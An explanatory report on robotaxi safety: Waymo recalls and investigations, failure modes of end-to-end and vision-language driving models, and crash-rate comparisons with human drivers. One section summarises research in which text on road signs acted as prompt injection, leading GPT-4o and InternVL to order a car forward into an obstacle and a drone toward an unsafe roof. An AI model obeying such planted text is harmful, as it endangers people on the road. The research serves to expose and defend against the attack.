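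Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents and introduced measures to improve awareness of closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the Bay Area incidents. The amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, describes a broader remedy. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June.

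### Closed lanes and police signals in November 2026

The remedy did not end the incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a new recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. These counts can't show whether the rate changed without the distance driven on freeways, and the two filings may define incidents differently. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

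California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the department cited three cars that had entered restricted construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The closed-lane recall had no final software remedy yet.

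Rivers puts each of these recalls at 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while a report listed by The Machine Record gives 3,871. The lower number matches the count in June's filing, which covered only fifth-generation systems, so someone probably carried it over by mistake. The higher number also fits a fleet that had grown since the spring, so it is more likely to be correct.

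The California DMV also cited an incident during a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. On 6 November, Highway Patrol cars were doing this on Interstate 280 so that officers could clear debris when a Waymo tried to pass them. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it then stayed back.

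Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, recalls being confused by his first traffic break as a driver in California. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway, because it was swerving with its lights on and the officer clearly didn't want him to overtake. A driver who has never learned the rule can still guess what the officer wants. Software that treats the patrol car as a slow vehicle changing lanes may identify the empty road beside it as a good place to overtake.

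The recall over manual traffic control followed a crash on 8 May 2026, described in TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection seemed clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstacle.

The car had read the officer's signal correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of view. Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco had also lost track of a person it could no longer see clearly. In the officer's case, the car needed to store the instruction as well as the officer's position. Wang and colleagues found that some ordinary cars already do something similar with signs.

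An instruction from a person is harder to store than one from a sign, because the software has to determine when the instruction ends. If the car discards an officer's signal too soon, it may drive into crossing traffic, but if it never discards the signal, it may keep waiting after the officer has left. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

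### School buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars respond to these buses after an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA describes how a Waymo approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side while children were getting off on the right.

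Waymo replied that the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop arm were not visible. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, which supports part of this explanation. But the car also passed a crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children from walking too close to it. The car then passed the stop arm, but it had already started to go around the bus, so detecting the arm at that point would have helped only if the software could abandon the manoeuvre safely.

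In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the NHTSA filing for its December 2025 recall, Waymo describes a different sequence. Its cars would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus and then move on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. The software includes features that keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

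The car misinterpreted the bus as trying to leave. It also made the wrong choice, because the law required it to wait even if it was in the bus's way. Waymo corrected the choice with an update that gives staying stopped priority over getting out of the way, which it installed on all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. The filing reports no collisions.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, after the company said it had fixed the problem (*U.S. expands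 investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

In its filing, Waymo links only 12 citations to the fault it corrected. At least eight of the Austin citations therefore had another cause, or Waymo had not traced them to this one. Waymo also wrote that its engineers found the fault while analysing "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that the cars had sometimes passed them before the August release too.

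The same violation happened in a different way in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out.

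The question suggests that the software had detected the bus but was uncertain about its signals. Asking a human was reasonable, but the car then depended on a person who could make the same mistake. A safer design could accept a "yes" at the risk of delaying the car, but require more evidence before accepting a "no". The November remedy would not have helped, because the car did not move off to get out of the bus's way. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another incident on 25 March.

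On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

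Most of the incidents happened after the remedy, but this is weaker evidence against it than it may seem. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the remedy, and roughly nine months of school followed before NHTSA announced the inquiry. Even if the remedy had cut monthly incidents by three quarters, slightly more would have happened after it than before.

Waymo's reply complicates this defence, however. If every incident led to a citation and none came after March, the later incidents all happened within about four and a half months of the remedy. To outnumber the earlier ones in that time, they must have continued at nearly half the earlier monthly rate or more. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, and cars may have passed buses without being cited. Waymo found the first event it links to the fault through its own monitoring, for example, and that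 event led to no citation.

### How often people pass school buses

In the January incident, five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them while the Waymo was waiting. The NTSB's report does not count the drivers who stopped, so it gives no violation rate, and a single incident could not show how people usually behave.

Waymo's safety board reviewed data on human drivers before it decided on the December recall, but the filing includes none of the figures. Checking Peña's claim that the cars outperform people requires those figures and the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered, because twenty violations in 1,000 encounters would be a much worse record than twenty in 100,000. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for every vehicle.

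### Why a fix may not carry over to new incidents

Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* concludes that the December recall did not fully solve the problem. One likely reason is that the recall corrected a particular cause but left others that could still lead a car to drive past a school bus.

A fix can also cover too few situations. According to the July filing, the freeway update improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic because of debris, so that improvement may never have applied. People who learn to stay behind a police car at roadworks would probably do the same elsewhere, but a rule tied to construction zones doesn't change how the software behaves outside them.

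Testing a fix on the incidents that prompted it provides little evidence about new ones. Suppose the updated software handles n randomly chosen scenes without failing. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the updated software handled all 13 freeway incidents in the June filing, its failure rate on such scenes could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The incidents fell on only three dates, and if the cars on each date met the same closure, there were three independent scenes and the upper limit rises to 63%. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent scenes without a failure. The original incidents are also not a random sample, because engineers designed the fix with them in mind. Simulation can produce thousands of variations on a closure, but someone has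 to choose the right things to vary, and a simulator that moves the cones around may never include a police car weaving across the road.

Later software updates can also undo a remedy. The features that kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses were there before August 2025 and caused this fault only after another part of the software changed. Engineers therefore have to repeat the old tests with each release, even when they haven't changed the part that failed. Restricting where the cars drive is more dependable, because a car that stays off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane. But the flood restrictions work only if Waymo can predict which roads will flood. If a car reaches water on any other road, its software still has to determine whether to stop.

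## Driving models trained end to end and models that read language

When Waymo's cars moved off too early beside school buses, engineers could change the priority that caused it because a separate part of the software decided when to clear the road. An end-to-end driving model, which usually learns by imitating human drivers, replaces most of the separate modules with a single learned one, so engineers have fewer places to make such a change.

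### Learning from recorded drivers

Developers record what a car's sensors registered at each moment, oᵢ, and what the driver did, aᵢ. They then adjust the model's parameters θ to minimise

Σ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ),

where π_θ(oᵢ) is the action the model chooses and ℓ is a number that grows as that action departs from the driver's. Nobody has to write a rule for traffic cones or decide in advance which classes of object matter, and ordinary journeys supply the training data.

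Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) explain in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that engineers who build a staged pipeline may leave out something that matters. The planner in such a pipeline also can't recover an object that the detector missed, whereas an end-to-end model can, in principle, pass faint evidence all the way to the controls. The disadvantage is that a purely end-to-end model may produce no record of how it labeled objects and predicted their paths before a crash. In Tempe, investigators could read the label and predicted path that Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg at each moment.

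Many models fall between the two designs. The model in *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first learns to mark lanes and predict other road users' movements. Its planner then uses the internal data that produces those outputs, together with the images.

Several companies develop such models. Some of the researchers behind *RAD* work at Horizon Robotics, a Chinese supplier of driving technology. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) presents an end-to-end model from the carmaker Xiaomi, and NVIDIA has developed another, Alpamayo-1.5. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. These papers report tests, mostly in simulation, and do not show what software the companies' production cars run.

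### How small errors grow

Suppose an imitating model steers slightly too far to the right and the car drifts 30 cm toward the kerb. Human drivers rarely drive that close to it, so the training data contain few examples of how to steer back. The model's next action is then less reliable and may take the car farther from familiar positions.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trace the problem to the assumption in most statistical learning that examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the training data. Driving violates this assumption because each action the model takes changes what it senses next.

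Ross and Bagnell had already worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the model's average error rate on situations that human drivers encounter, T the number of decisions in a journey, and 1 the highest cost of a single step. Compared with the human driver, the added cost is at most

T²ε.

If the chance of an error at each step is ε = 0.001 and a journey has T = 100 steps, the model makes 0.1 errors per journey on average. If the car recovered at once, each error would add one wrong step, for an average of 0.1 wrong steps per journey. In the worst case, an error comes at the start and the model acts wrongly for all 100 steps, so the upper bound on the average is 0.1 × 100 = 10 wrong steps. At ten decisions a second, this journey lasts ten seconds. For a one-minute journey (T = 600), the average with immediate recovery is 0.6 wrong steps and the upper bound is 360.

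The bound is a worst case, and a car that drifts slightly will often recover. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, show that some methods avoid quadratic growth in error under certain conditions.

One practical remedy, DAgger, is to let the partly trained model act, have an expert label the right actions in the situations the model reaches, and add those labels to the training data. This is hard to do in real traffic, where the model's errors are dangerous. Codevilla and colleagues instead disturbed the controls while their expert, a program with full knowledge of the simulated world, was driving. The recordings therefore included the expert's corrections.

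Driving models can also fail in familiar situations. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) points out that training usually rewards a model for matching recorded positions, without checking that a car could follow the path between them. A plan can therefore score well against the recording and still be difficult for the car's controller to carry out.

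### Learning a cue instead of a cause

A model can also match the driver's actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical models trained on the same journeys. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other sees the same view with the dashboard masked. The first model learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. The second model has less information, but without the light it has to learn to brake for pedestrians ahead.

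The example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in video games and simple control tasks by showing models the previous action. These models either needed many more demonstrations than models that did not see the previous action or failed completely. In Pong, seeing the previous action improved the model's predictions on recordings it had not trained on but lowered its score when it played.

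In a driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, a model that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. However, it drove only 54% as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. Past positions are useful for driving, but they also reveal what the driver was already doing, so a model can learn to repeat the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the "copycat problem".

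Codevilla and colleagues found a version of this problem in which the car stays stopped. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and records ten frames a second. The driver keeps the car still in the first 299 frames and presses the accelerator in the last. A model that has learned only to stay still when its speed is zero will never set off on the road, but it is wrong in only one of these 300 frames, so learning to read the traffic light barely improves its score.

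The researchers tested for this "inertia problem" in CARLA, a driving simulator, by counting journeys in which the car stayed still for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. More training data made these failures more frequent, because the extra hours mostly repeated the same common situations. Models trained on 10 hours of driving outperformed those trained on 100 in most conditions. Having the model also estimate the car's speed from the images reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

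In one test, the best end-to-end model completed 97% of journeys without a serious collision on empty streets in the town where it had trained. In dense traffic, in a new town and new weather, it completed 24%. A more modular system completed only 10% under those conditions, so the modular design was no safer in this test. Two models that differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples also behaved differently in dense traffic. One crashed more often, and the other stopped when nothing was in the way.

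### Training on the consequences

Both failures are hard to detect in an open-loop test, which compares a model's outputs with a recording. In a closed loop, the model's actions determine what it senses next. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the mismatch between the two settings as one of goals, since imitation minimises the difference from the expert at each step but driving requires good results over a whole sequence of steps.

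Closed-loop training lets the model act and learn from the consequences, usually in simulation. Gao and colleagues chose 4,305 risky scenes in dense traffic from 2,000 hours of human driving. They reconstructed each scene as a three-dimensional environment that can generate new camera images as the car moves, then trained the model in 3,968 of these environments and kept 337 for testing.

Training alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning, a method in which the model tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. The model received a penalty for hitting something or straying too far from the human driver's path. The algorithm passed part of each penalty back to the actions that led up to it, so the model could learn from a steering error made several steps before a collision. The method also counters causal confusion, such as braking only when already braking. A model with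 that habit will hit the car ahead, and the penalty discourages the habit.

| Reinforcement steps per imitation step | Collision ratio |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 |
| 2 | 0.137 |
| 4 | 0.089 |
| 8 | 0.125 |
| Reinforcement only | 0.143 |

The best mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning reduced collisions from about 77 of the 337 test scenes to about 30. The "3×" reduction in the abstract is relative to other published models. Imitation still helped, since the model trained by reinforcement learning alone crashed more often than the best mixture and strayed farther from the human path.

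However, the other road users in these scenes replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car. Each attempt ended once the car had strayed too far, partly because the reconstructed images became unreliable, so the model practised correcting only small deviations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reconstruct pedestrians and low-light scenes poorly, both of which were central in Tempe.

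More recent results are consistent with this. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* reports that closed-loop training substantially reduced its model's collision rate, though this is the developer's own comparison in simulation. *Lao Siji* describes the remaining failures in more detail. Over three training runs, its final model still caused 44 front collisions, many of them with crossing or oncoming traffic. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the human driver's timing was known, the model was ahead of the human driver, typically by two seconds. Speed rules that the developers had added may have contributed. A second round of self-correction brought no clear improvement.

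### Adding knowledge from language

Closed-loop training still covers only the situations that someone has put into the simulator. Models that combine vision and language might do better in rare scenes because they also learn from large amounts of text and images from the internet. For example, such a model may have learned from text what a police traffic break is, even if it was never trained on a recording of one like the break that a Waymo tried to pass in November 2026.

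Direct evidence for this hope is limited. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that large models trained on internet data cope better with difficult images, but they say that whether this carries over to driving has not been studied enough. They built a test called DriveBench to find out whether such models' answers about driving scenes depend on the images at all.

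The test contains 20,498 question-answer pairs about perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behavior. The researchers gave 12 models clean images, images with 15 kinds of disturbance (such as fog, darkness, motion blur and a failed camera), and completely black images. Another language model scored the answers out of 100.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 75.8 on planning questions with clean images, 75.4 with disturbed images and 73.2 with black ones. It could produce a plausible plan without seeing the street, because advice such as keeping a safe distance suits most streets and scored well.

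Multiple-choice questions leave less room for such generalities. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about how a marked object was moving. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%.

| | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, smaller version | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, larger version | 50.0 | 50.0 |
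| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, larger version | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Four of the seven models did about as well without the image as with it. The questions stated which camera had recorded the object and where it appeared in the picture, so a model could guess fairly well from the text alone. The other three fell to chance or below without the image, so their answers depended on it.

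Disturbing the images also lowered people's scores much more than most models' scores. On questions about the car's own behavior, people's scores fell from 69.5 to 54.1, while GPT-4o's fell only from 45.4 to 44.3. GPT-4o's score may have changed so little because its answers depended little on the image, rather than because the model is robust to disturbed images.

In the models' favor, several became less willing to answer when a question mentioned the disturbance, and some replied that they could not tell how the object was moving. An ordinary classifier usually cannot give such an answer when fog hides a car. But the models rarely gave this warning unprompted, as a car would need them to. The models in DriveBench are at least two generations old as of late 2026, and most had no special training for driving, so their scores are a poor guide to current driving models. The test with black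 images is still a useful check for any newer model.

### Detecting an obstacle without braking for it

A newer model can use the image and still not act on it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*. The model receives camera images and a record of the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and then plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

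One study tested a driving model on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the lane. With the obstacle present, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. The model had registered the obstacle, since a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal image data whether one was there. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 m away, planned paths entered the space it occupied.

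To test what the plan depended on, the researchers removed one input at a time. Removing the record of the car's own motion changed the planned forward movement about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. This resembles the copycat problem of 2020, in a far larger model. The written reasoning also had little influence on the plan. When the researchers turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned path became 0.41 m longer.

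The model also drove in reconstructed scenes in which the car ahead stopped. In 24 scenes where the model had to brake, it slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the stopped car in 13. It did not hit the car ahead when that car kept moving.

Alpamayo-1.5 could plan a stop. The model creates a path by refining a random starting point in steps, and the researchers added a correction at each step that pushed the path away from the obstacle. When the correction had the obstacle's exact position, it eliminated all 13 collisions without retraining the model. In the paired scenes, it cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle to 14.5%. All of the remaining hits involved obstacles 8 m away, where there was not always room to stop.

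A real car would have to estimate the position itself. In new locations within the same simulator, estimates from the model's own image data cut the share from 65.0% to 11.7%. The estimates did not work in the second simulator. Even after adjustment, they were better at distinguishing vehicles from empty road than at distinguishing stopped vehicles from moving ones.

These experiments give some evidence that written reasoning can help an image-based hazard detector, but it added little to what a better detector already got from the image. Adding the reasoning to the first detector raised the share of hazards it caught from 71% to 87%, while false alarms rose from 11% to 18%. Adding it to the better detector raised the share caught by only 0.9 percentage points and false alarms by 16.7 points.

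All the hazards were synthetic, and Cercola and colleagues do not estimate how often the model would crash on real roads. Ordinary test recordings would rarely reveal the problem, because human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle at speed. The researchers found a similarly weak response in Senna, another driving model that uses language. It chose to slow down or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a hazard, even though it often described the stopped vehicle.

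### Text in the scene taken as a command

A model that can read road signs can also read signs put up to mislead it. Unlike the adversarial stickers described earlier, these signs carry ordinary words that people can read too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, argues that each capability added to a robot or vehicle, including language, gives attackers something new to target.

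Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether models would follow such text as an instruction. They assumed the attacker knew the vehicle's task and the developers' standing instructions to the model, but not the model's inner workings. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL, chose the driving actions. In the first test, the researchers added signs digitally to driving images, including images they had not used to design the signs. In the second, they printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car. Another robot vehicle was in the car's way, so the correct command was to stop.

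The table shows how often each model gave the command the attacker wanted. The digital results are for images not used in the design.

| Test | Model | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally altered driving images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Digitally altered driving images | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
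| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's command even without a sign, so the signs affected it less than the last column suggests. GPT-4o was more vulnerable, probably because it reads text better. The physical results seem to count commands given in response to photographs, not collisions. In a separate flight simulator, a sign diverted a drone to an unsafe roof in 92% of runs, but the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign.

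GPT-4o's explanations show that it had recognized the danger. In one case, it identified the vehicle ahead and wrote that moving forward could cause a crash, but commanded the car to proceed because of the sign. A human driver who saw the same sign on a stationary vehicle would stop.

None of these tests involved a full-size car or a commercial driving system. A car with separate emergency braking based on radar or lidar might still stop, regardless of the language model's command, because the text would not affect the braking system.

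A filter that removed all text from the images would block the attack, but it would also remove the temporary signs and handwritten notices that a car needs to understand at roadworks. Checking who issued an instruction is impractical on a public street, where anyone from a police officer to a stranded driver may have a good reason to hold up a sign. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model has to judge whether an instruction suits the circumstances. That judgment requires the same general knowledge that developers hope will help these models in rare scenes.

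## How these failures compare with the human crash record

A driving system can fail in ways that no person would and still crash less often than people do. Judging whether these systems are more dangerous overall therefore requires counting crashes over a known distance, rather than looking at individual cases. Few companies publish how far their cars drive, so most of the evidence concerns Waymo.

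### Waymo's comparison

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo did the analysis itself, using methods its researchers had published in peer-reviewed journals. The benchmark is the number of crashes that average local drivers would have had over the same distance. It is based on police records and estimates of miles driven, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the benchmark, because an estimated 32% are never reported to the police.

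| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are approximate and assume the human rate is known exactly, so they reflect chance variation in Waymo's count but not error from a poorly chosen benchmark.

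The reduction varies widely by type of crash. The next table gives the main types among crashes with any injury, whoever was at fault.

| Crash type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
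| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected for human drivers. A car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind, so this type of crash is the hardest for Waymo to reduce.

### A second analysis

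Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined Waymo's crash record in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. During the period they studied, NHTSA required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, whereas people leave many crashes unreported. To make Waymo's crashes comparable with those of human drivers, the researchers read the company's description of each incident and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

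In about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often, but this figure is based on only two crashes. Other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often, but the interval runs from 65% less to 3% more. Three crashes with cyclists were too few to show a difference.

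Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. The researchers excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless incidents as too minor, and 139 of those would have to count for Waymo to match the human rate. Across all companies, 16% of the excluded incidents had reports that mentioned police involvement. If 16% of Waymo's excluded incidents had counted, its rate would still have been about 44% lower than the human rate.

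The crash descriptions sometimes omit injuries. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify descriptions from all robotaxi companies. In 7.5% of crashes with a recorded injury, the description did not mention the injury and the model classified the crash as too minor to report. These omissions are far too few to explain the difference between the crash records of Waymo and human drivers.

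### Objections and replies

Both analyses depend on Waymo for the crash reports and the mileage. Waymo replies that federal rules require it to report any crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, and that anyone can download its data. But no national rule requires it to report mileage. Insurance claims provide a partial check on the crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that Waymo did with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The study covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers overall.

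A second objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that their study compares Waymo with how people actually drive, not how well they could. Waymo says the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current safety, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. To match Waymo, those drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average. The insurance study made a somewhat stricter comparison, with people driving recent car models, and still found that Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

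The estimated safety benefit also depends on the area used for the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. With the lower benchmark and a smaller count of Waymo's own crashes, the reduction in injury crashes is 76% instead of 90%. Waymo's weighting seems fairer, since crowded streets have more crashes.

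Critics also argue that the robotaxis drive on easier roads. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that about half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with limits of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both analyses exclude freeways from the human figures, and Waymo adjusts for location, but neither adjusts for the time of day. Jacobs finds it surprising that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark (41% against 27%). Robotaxis may do more of their driving at night, so those shares don't show that they drive worse then.

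The comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure Waymo's safety on freeways, where its cars drove into closed lanes in 2026. It also leaves out dangerous behavior that doesn't lead to a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

Remote assistants help Waymo's cars in some difficult situations, so the crash rates describe the service as a whole. They can't show how safely the software would drive without that help, though the combined record is what matters to other people on the road. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance conforms to industry best practice.

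An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury figures even if the driving is no better. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved empty cars. Across all companies, Jang compares crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Of these, 66% of crashes with human drivers caused an injury, compared with 28% of all driverless crashes and 44% of those with someone in the driverless car. Jang therefore estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between the human and driverless rates. Empty cars can't explain the 82% drop in airbag-deployment crashes that Waymo cites, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Injury crashes fell by the same percentage.

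### Dawn, dusk and turning

Some research suggests that automated cars do worse than people in particular conditions. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The study matched crashes in similar circumstances and estimated an odds ratio for each condition. An odds ratio above 1 means that the condition is more common in crashes of automated vehicles than in otherwise similar crashes of human-driven ones.

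The ratio for automated driving systems was 5.25 at dawn or dusk and 1.99 when turning. It was below 1 in most other conditions, including rain (0.34), rear-end crashes (0.46) and crashes in which one vehicle hit another's side (0.17). Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light and long shadows confuse the sensors, and that turning requires predicting what many other road users will do. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

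The abstract describes the crashes as 5.25 times more frequent, but the matched crash records alone can't establish how often they occur. If automated cars did a larger share of their driving at dusk than human drivers did, the ratio could exceed 1 even if they were no more likely to crash per mile.

The ratio also depends heavily on the matching. Of the automated vehicles' crashes, 3.5% happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human drivers'. The 3.5% includes 1,001 crashes of cars that had only driver assistance. Even if none of those had happened at dawn or dusk, the unmatched odds ratio for automated driving systems would be about 1.4.

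A person, rather than the automation, was driving in 72% of the crashes in which a car equipped with an automated driving system hit a human-driven vehicle from behind. The data come mainly from California between 2016 and 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), so they mostly predate today's large driverless fleets.

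More recent data suggest the opposite about turning. Jang compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human ones. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. A language model classified the crash types, but its errors alone could explain the difference only if it had missed more than half of these crashes. Jang warns that the two studies address different questions. Still, this result and Waymo's low number of injury crashes at intersections suggest that turning is not a particular weakness of current robotaxis. Neither Jang nor Waymo reports a comparable result for dawn and dusk.

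### What people get wrong

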